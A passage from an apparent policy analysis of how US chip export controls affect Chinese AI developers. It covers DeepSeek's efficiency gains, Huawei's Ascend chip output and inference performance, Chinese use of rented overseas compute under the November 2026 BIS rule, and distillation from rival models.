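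DeepSeek's engineers estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the newer model matches closed frontier models on standard tests of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but falls short on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists its off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Early outside tests reported in the same article suggest that the model is good value for money but has no clear lead in capability.

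These savings have not ended DeepSeek's chip shortage. At launch, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much to use as the smaller V4-Flash, which DeepSeek attributed to "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (ARY News, *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*). The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limits on V4's output to last until Huawei shipped new systems in bulk, and that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. In October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still described DeepSeek as unable to buy the compute it needed. DeepSeek has since released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

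### Did the limits cause the efficiency?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that researchers with limited compute "come up with extremely smart algorithms". Nvidia loses sales to the controls, so he has an interest in the argument. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that chip bans, rather than money, were the company's problem. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show which methods the shortage produced.

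The history of the methods only partly supports Huang's view. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture-of-experts to 1991 and its use in large language models to work from 2017 onwards, much of it at Google, which had plenty of chips. The worst bottleneck in V3's training was the network between servers, which carried 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside a server. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside the server, but buyers of unrestricted chips use similar networks between servers and so face the same bottleneck. DeepSeek did make one choice that looks like an adaptation to the H800, which was to save enough memory to avoid splitting individual matrices across chips, a common technique that relies on very fast links inside the server. Any developer also has a commercial reason to make its models cheaper to run.

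Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a response across the whole of Chinese AI. They combined Chinese policy documents, records of open-weight model releases, activity on the software-sharing site GitHub, research papers, company affiliations and American patents. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.)

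For research, they searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics: model compression, efficient fine-tuning, efficient inference, efficient training, memory savings, and use on phones and other small devices. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count of author contributions from the Chinese count, then calculated how much that gap had changed since the third quarter of 2022, just before the October controls. China's lead grew on several topics, including compression, fine-tuning, inference and small devices.

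This measure cannot separate a turn towards efficiency from the general growth of Chinese research. If each country began with 100 contributions on compression, and China's AI output then doubled while America's rose by half, the measure would rise by 50 even if neither country's research interests had changed. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI output did grow sharply compared with American output. Comparing efficiency papers with other AI papers from the same country would have removed much of this problem. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and set off a worldwide rush into language models.

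The GitHub analysis does include a comparison group. It tracks "forks", copies of a project that developers make to work on it, in the weeks around the US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the US export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The analysis used other software projects to filter out general changes in activity.

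However, Jin and colleagues had to guess developers' countries from the time of day, counting forks made in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. If those hours are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the European working day and the American morning. The CHIPS Act is also an odd event to include, since it mainly subsidised American chipmaking. If the last window extends five weeks past the December 2024 controls, it also includes the release of V3, which gave developers everywhere a reason to copy language-model projects.

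Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, which is all the study's design can support. They also show that China's official support for open-source technology dates to at least 2015, well before the chip controls. The study's evidence is stronger on how Chinese models spread. American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open-weight models at broadly similar rates, although the models hardly appear in American patents. Volunteers and companies also improve the models after release. Among 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. A developer short of chips can therefore gain from work others do on their own hardware.

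### How much compute does better research need?

If efficient methods take a lot of compute to invent, chip limits should slow their discovery. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, used one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them took many chips at once.

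Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. DeepSeek had far more compute than these caps allow. Its training cluster alone had 256 times as many chips as the eight-H100 cap.

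The estimates leave out failed experiments and the larger trials that show whether a method still works at scale, so they understate the compute that researchers used. Researchers under a cap would probably waste less compute, though. The total computation required is growing about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will require the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Controls that did little to slow research in 2024 could therefore slow it more by 2028.

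Barnett's result also weakens the claim that the controls made DeepSeek efficient. If half of the important methods needed no more than eight good chips, a talented company could have found many of them with or without a shortage. Barnett accepts that scarcity may push researchers towards methods that need less compute, but he cannot test this because his data come from a period when the leading developers had ample compute.

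Counting innovations treats a minor improvement and the transformer as equals. Sanderson and colleagues instead measured the value of each by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same performance

They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large models. They made estimates from earlier papers and then trained two small models, with 50 million and 110 million parameters:

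| Method | Type | Gain in earlier papers | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |

Layer normalisation keeps the values inside a network at a steady size, and rotary embeddings mark the positions of tokens. Sparse attention links each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shrinks the cache. According to estimates in earlier papers, the largest gains come from methods that need scale. The transformer, which Sanderson and colleagues also classify as compute-dependent, brought a gain of 20 to 50.

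The experiments only weakly support this division. Neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline, even in the larger model, so the evidence that they help at scale comes from the older papers. The gains from the "independent" methods shrank as the model grew, though by definition they should have held steady. Two model sizes, both thousands of times smaller than V3, are too few to establish a trend. However, other work supports the central point that mixture-of-experts, the source of most of V3's compute savings, helps developers with many chips the most.

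### What efficiency does to shares at the frontier

DeepSeek published its methods, its model weights and much of its code, so American companies can use them. The sharing tends to go one way, because the leading American companies publish much less about their own methods. If effective compute is chips multiplied by efficiency, a company with ten times the chips of an equally efficient rival has ten times the effective compute. If the rival triples its efficiency, that advantage falls to 3.3 times, then returns to ten once the larger company copies the method. If the method works better with more compute, tripling the rival's efficiency but multiplying the larger company's by six, the advantage grows to 20 times once both use it.

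For this reason, efficiency is unlikely to give DeepSeek a larger share of frontier work than it would have had without the controls. DeepSeek would have to find methods that it would not otherwise have found, and rivals would have to be slow to adopt them. Efficiency can still help DeepSeek recover much of the share that the controls take away, which weakens the composition effect without reversing it.

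Training compute at the frontier has grown about fourfold a year, according to the estimates that Ansari cites, and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold. By a rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods would trail by about 11 months at that rate. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails by three to six months, which corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 1.9 to 3.5 times. Better methods could explain the difference, but so could more chips than outsiders assume, training on rivals' outputs, or benchmarks that overstate the follower's performance.

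The defenders' reply is persuasive about who leads, but it gives less support to their claim that the controls gain time. When American companies adopt DeepSeek's methods, they move faster too. If the shortage did produce methods that nobody would otherwise have found so soon, the controls caused every developer to reach a given level of capability sooner, including dangerous levels. Developers with few chips benefit as well, since each year of progress lowers the cost of the same capability.

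None of this shows that DeepSeek's efficiency is linked to less care about safety. The tables of contents in its reports on V3, V4 and V4.1-Flash list no section on testing for dangerous capabilities, which is a poor sign by the standards of observable practice set out earlier. But such a section was already missing in 2024, and that has not changed as the company's chip supply has varied. High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023, after the first chip controls, so there is no earlier period of unrestricted access to compare with.

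V3's budget also makes it hard to blame the omission on scarce compute. The final stage of training, which shaped how the model responds to users, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Safety tests on the same scale would have cost about $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Skilled staff and weeks of delay cost more, and a company trying to catch up might well be reluctant to accept them. But that reluctance would come from competition, and a trailing company with all the chips it wanted would have the same reason for it.

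## Huawei's chips as a replacement for Nvidia's

DeepSeek has been counting on Huawei to ease its chip shortage. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, which account for most of China's domestic output of AI computing power. If Ascend chips could fully replace Nvidia's, the American controls would no longer limit how much frontier work Chinese developers do. If the controls also sped up that replacement, critics could fairly say the controls had strengthened the developers they were meant to hold back.

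### What a replacement has to match

Nvidia's newest chips come from TSMC, which prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines. Export controls keep those machines from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints fine layers in several passes, which slows production and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density through 2030.

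A designer can make up for low density with larger dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, the share of good dies of area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for its new Ascend 950 than for the 910C, its best chip in 2025, because it now depends much more on SMIC. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Smaller dies have higher yields at the same defect density. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres come out good, the yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of the 950's, and 18% for one of 665, roughly the size of the 910C's.

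Analysts often express a chip's speed in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and its newer Ascend 950 as only about 0.5, while Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5. The two Huawei figures are not strictly comparable, because the 910C lacks native support for the 8-bit arithmetic used to rate the 950.

Chips also need memory that can keep them supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacked memory dies joined to the computing die by thousands of tiny wires. Huawei's domestic suppliers are CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC. Both are only starting to make HBM in quantity.

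Huawei is most competitive in networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's current racks, and its next system will join 8,192. In that larger system, distant chips share links that can become congested. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive at a distant chip more slowly.

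Specialists disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model named R2 on Ascends, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Shan and Patel, who tested the 950PR, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Much of their evidence concerns the code DeepSeek released for Ascends in September 2026. Both views may be right about different tasks, because software that runs a finished model well can still fail in a training run across thousands of chips.

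### Memory limits output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Within the estimate's uncertainty, that share could be as high as 6%.

HBM is the scarcest input, as the likely sources of memory for those 1.5 million chips show:

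| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts, which requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. It keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

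Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, though the reason would change:

2026: 73 (memory gap) × 2.7 (gap in compute per gigabyte) ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's and do more computing per gigabyte of memory. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

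The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures don't support that claim, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Nvidia's projected output for 2028. They do support the narrower conclusion that Huawei is very unlikely to catch up this decade.

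Huawei makes only some of the AI chips that Chinese developers use. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also make them, and Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad.

### The Horinger data centre

Production estimates rely heavily on supply-chain reports. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) instead used overhead imagery to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

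Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four appeared to be running, as suggested by water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around fans, which are a sign of movement in this type of image. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were in the racks from Huawei's sales over time, allowing four months for installation. Their estimate was about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

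Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, even if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact. The images show cooling equipment but not chips, so the estimates of the number and type of chips depend on the sales model.

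Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison is therefore some evidence of the largest training run that a Chinese developer could carry out at a single site in China, but weaker evidence of the country's total compute. It also overstates China's own manufacturing capability, since a teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

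Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data center will have 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, when its fourth building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028, when another building should add Ascend 950s. The Ascend 950 building would add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts, while the three buildings running now provide 81,000 for 170 megawatts. On these estimates, the newer chips would deliver less computing per megawatt than the ones running now.

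### Running models on Ascends

In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. TechNode reports the company's figures for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream produced about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input came from a cache, which takes much less computation than processing it from scratch. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic ran on Huawei's chips.

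For a company short of chips, the total work each chip can do matters more than speed for one user. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the same release, reports that the 950DT reached 94% of a rival chip's speed for a single stream under light load, but only 33% of its total throughput for reading and 42% for writing. Another item, 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), gives revenue of 117.9 yuan an hour per Ascend and 318.1 yuan on the comparison platform. Each Ascend therefore earned 37% as much, though the item presents the lower number as a cost advantage.

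Neither item names the rival chip. If it was Nvidia's B300, the Ascend did better than its specifications suggest, because the B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on Ascends would bring in about three-quarters as much revenue as a dollar spent on B300s. For running models, Huawei therefore already offers a usable substitute to anyone who can get enough of its chips.

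### Which models developers trained on Chinese chips

Training is harder because pre-training, its most demanding stage, requires thousands of chips to work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results. On 17 June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Two weeks later, Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model entirely on domestic chips.

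| Model | Developer | Chips | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark V3.5 | iFlytek | Huawei Ascend | Training |
| Ernie 5.1 | Baidu | Baidu Kunlun | Training |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Domestic, unnamed | Pre-training |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | About 50,000, reportedly Ascend | All stages |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All stages |

The iFlytek and Baidu entries come from 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The ByteDance and China Telecom entries come from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Meituan did not name its supplier, but Shen (2026) notes in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that the company used Huawei's communication software.

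The most important case is LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*. By a rough estimate, its pre-training took slightly more computation than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was reportedly trained on Nvidia chips. Meituan says the model matches or beats several leading American models on some coding and agent benchmarks. Those results put it near the frontier on those tasks, but they are not evidence that anyone has trained one of the world's most capable models on Chinese chips.

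Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether such a run is technically plausible. Meituan's figures imply that the run did not need much performance from each chip. The company reports "millions of accelerator-days", which means at least two million, or 48 million chip-hours. That is 18 times the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's main run for about three times the arithmetic, so each of Meituan's chips did at most about a sixth as much work per hour as DeepSeek's H800s. This estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts. Slower chips explain part of the difference, and immature software probably explains some of the rest.

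Training on domestic chips also took a great deal of engineering. 数智前线 reports that Meituan began working with domestic chips in 2023 and had to write or rewrite many basic routines that come ready-made with Nvidia's software. When iFlytek moved its training to Ascends, it at times had more than a thousand engineers working on the problem at its headquarters. The same report suggests that DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia for training because it wanted to reach the frontier quickly.

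### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The controls on Nvidia's chips should help Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot buy those chips have more reason to buy Huawei's, and the guaranteed demand gives Huawei and its suppliers money and experience. The other controls should hold Huawei back, because it makes fewer and weaker chips when SMIC cannot buy the best chipmaking machines and Huawei itself cannot buy foreign memory. Whether the controls as a whole have sped up Chinese chipmaking depends on which effect is larger.

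There is good evidence that demand moved from American chips to Chinese ones. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Huawei and Enflame, another Chinese chipmaker, gained market share by filling the gap left by American companies. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, which suggests that many of Huawei's customers would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei benefits most clearly in software, because each developer that moves to its Ascend chips finds faults and writes code that the next can use. Meituan began its work with domestic chips the year after the first chip controls, and 数智前线 gives security of supply as one of Meituan's motives.

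A guaranteed market raises output only if a lack of customers was limiting it. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Even with extra orders, Huawei cannot make more Ascend chips this year without more memory. Those orders may encourage the Chinese memory maker CXMT to invest, and analysts expect it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It is unknown how much of that expansion would have happened anyway. Huawei released the first version of CANN, its software for Ascend chips, in 2018, and Alibaba's chip unit began developing its AI chip in 2020, both before the October 2022 export controls.

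The evidence that the controls held back supply is more direct. Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM just before the controls on memory took effect. Huawei built the 910C with those parts. As they ran out, it turned to the 950, which has smaller dies and, in the 950PR version, slower memory. This comes close to a before-and-after test of how much access to foreign manufacturing helped Huawei, although it also designed the 950 for different tasks.

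Packaging provides another comparison, because China can still import many of the machines that join dies together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei has used the technique to stack two layers of circuits in its 2026 phone chip and reports a 54% gain in density. Chinese engineers thus progressed quickly where they could buy the tools. Critics can also cite this case, since Huawei might have put less effort into stacking if SMIC could have printed smaller transistors. But Huawei does not plan to stack circuits in an Ascend until 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship a chip with stacked circuits.

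"Chinese chipmaking" can also mean either the chips Chinese companies design or the factories in China that make chips. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept using TSMC and Samsung. It would have better chips and more of them, but SMIC and CXMT would have lost an important customer, and China's factories might be less advanced in AI chips than they are now. Defenders of the controls therefore have the stronger case on how much compute Chinese developers can use before 2030, while critics have the stronger case on China's independence from foreign suppliers, which the controls have given every Chinese company a reason to want. However, Huawei's output so far does not suggest that this independence gives Chinese developers more compute than open trade would have.

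### What replacement would mean for safety

As long as Chinese developers want chips that only American companies and their allies can supply, Washington can in principle attach terms to a sale, including terms on safety. A complete Chinese supply chain would end that leverage, though Washington has made little use of it for safety so far. American rules have depended much more on where a buyer has its headquarters than on how it tests its models.

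Foreign governments would also lose their influence gradually. A developer can serve its users on Ascends and keep its Nvidia chips for training, so governments would lose influence over how models are run before they lost influence over how models are trained. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, threats to withhold Nvidia chips could become much less effective against one important developer while Huawei's total output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

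The effect on Chinese companies' relations with their own government is more speculative. Huawei cannot fill all its orders, and if officials influence who gets the chips, a developer's access to compute could depend on staying in favour with them. The government could use this power to require testing before release, and it would have far more leverage over Chinese companies than any foreign regulator. It could equally reward speed and discourage companies from publishing embarrassing test results. The available reports on Huawei's production and customers document the shortage but not official rationing, and they include no case of a developer changing its safety practices because it moved to Ascend chips.

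Chi and Xu report how one Chinese developer, MiniMax, responded to scarce compute. In December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. His engineers redesigned the model to do less calculation and to use cheap solid-state drives, and he credits the changes with a 55-fold gain in efficiency over two months. By his account, the shortage limited MiniMax's capability and took up engineering time. Chi and Xu do not report whether it also reduced the company's safety testing.

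## Rented overseas computing and training on rivals' outputs

Chinese developers who cannot get enough chips at home have rented remote access to Nvidia chips in other countries. They are also accused of saving compute by training on the answers of stronger American models. In 2026 the US government restricted the renting, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy.

### How a lab in China trains on chips abroad

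A developer in Shenzhen can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights without the chips ever entering China. American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the fund manager Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

This gap is older than the chip controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces it to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine article from August 2026, a Chinese customer could still break the law by renting restricted chips without a licence while on the Entity List,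 hiding behind a shell company or smuggling the chips home.

People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home. This suits Huawei's Ascend chips, which are much better at running models than at training them. ByteDance and Alibaba are the most visible companies to have moved training overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

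Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute China rents overseas. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, and calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could therefore add more than 60% to China's own stock. The 60% figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement of actual rentals.

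### The guidance of May 2026

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on a different arrangement, in which a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary obtains the chips itself. A November 2023 rule requires a licence for this wherever the subsidiary is. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters may therefore have concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that it still applied. BIS did allow genuine operators of existing data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

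The guidance made it harder for Chinese companies to own advanced chips abroad but still allowed them to rent chips from Malaysian or Japanese owners.

### What the November rule requires

Under the rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count as well. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule applies to data centres in any country, and BIS will review applications case by case.

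This is still legally a control on chips, and Wiley Rein notes that it narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. A bill that would let the Commerce Department directly regulate remote access passed the House 369–22 in January 2026 but was still pending in the Senate in November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

Because the licence attaches to the chips, the rule sets separate terms for chips already abroad. An operator that starts supplying Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. An operator that was supplying them before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. One that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that needs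 new chips every few years.

The limit applies jointly to "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under it by splitting a large cluster among several buildings.

A separate requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips. Advanced chips bound for these five countries now need a licence whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Some invented cases show how the two requirements fit together:

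| Case | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A French operator imports 1,000 H100s to rent to a lab in Beijing | Yes | Chinese customer above the limit |
| The French operator imports only 500, at an unlinked site | No | Below the limit |
| A Malaysian operator imports 500 H100s for local banks | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company sends 1,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia for American customers | No | Exempt, with monthly reports |
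| The American company rents those 1,000 chips to the lab in Beijing | Yes | Chinese customer above the limit |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to recommend products | No | Exemption for commercial recommender systems |

The exemption for recommender systems could be hard to enforce. Chips that rank products or videos can also train language models, and several of China's largest AI developers run online shops or social media. An operator would have to know both who its customer is and what the customer is computing.

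### The limit in chips

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which is 15,800 for each chip. The limit in H100s is then

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Newer chips reach it sooner. By the ratio that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. That comes to about 56,000 for each chip:

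12,000,000 / 56,000 ≈ 214

This is just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Tencent's Japanese contract would be about 20 times the limit even if each B200 counted as only one H100.

The limit rules out large pre-training runs at a rented site but leaves room for research and small models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips could train a V3 in about five months. A model like V4-Pro, which needs about three times as much computation, would take well over a year and be out of date by the time it was finished.

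A lab might also rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and use them to serve customers, generate training data or try out ideas. Pre-training one model across the sites would be much harder, and connecting them well enough to do so would probably make them linked data centres.

### The first effects

Chinese companies began reacting before the rule appeared. In early November, Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity at European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota. According to AsiaOne, a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad, and smaller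 labs were considering the same.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The article also reports that Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

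These reports are weak evidence of the rule's effects. The rule was a week old when The Business Times published them, and existing services have until February to obtain licences. Moonshot's figure is a forecast that depends on a complete cut-off, but BIS could still license some of its suppliers. Z.ai was already late, which one of the sources partly blamed on American companies' safeguards against distillation. People close to a lab may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, such as explaining a late product or encouraging opposition to the rule during the comment period, open until 19 January 2027.

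The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 fell 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. If American AI developers rent the capacity, the rule will shift compute to them as well as withholding it from Chinese developers. The effect on average risk will depend on which companies rent it, because many American clients are not involved in frontier AI.

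### Distillation as a substitute for compute

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a more capable "teacher". It sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. The developer needs only the text of the answers, which any paying customer can obtain.

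Training on another model's outputs saves compute by avoiding trial and error. To learn hard problems by trial and error, a model has to generate many attempts and learn from the few that work. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, each success takes about 100 answers' worth of compute. A teacher model that can already solve the problem supplies a worked solution in one or two. DeepSeek used this technique with its own models when it trained V3 on some of the reasoning of an R1-series model. The dispute is over developers who use a competitor's model without permission.

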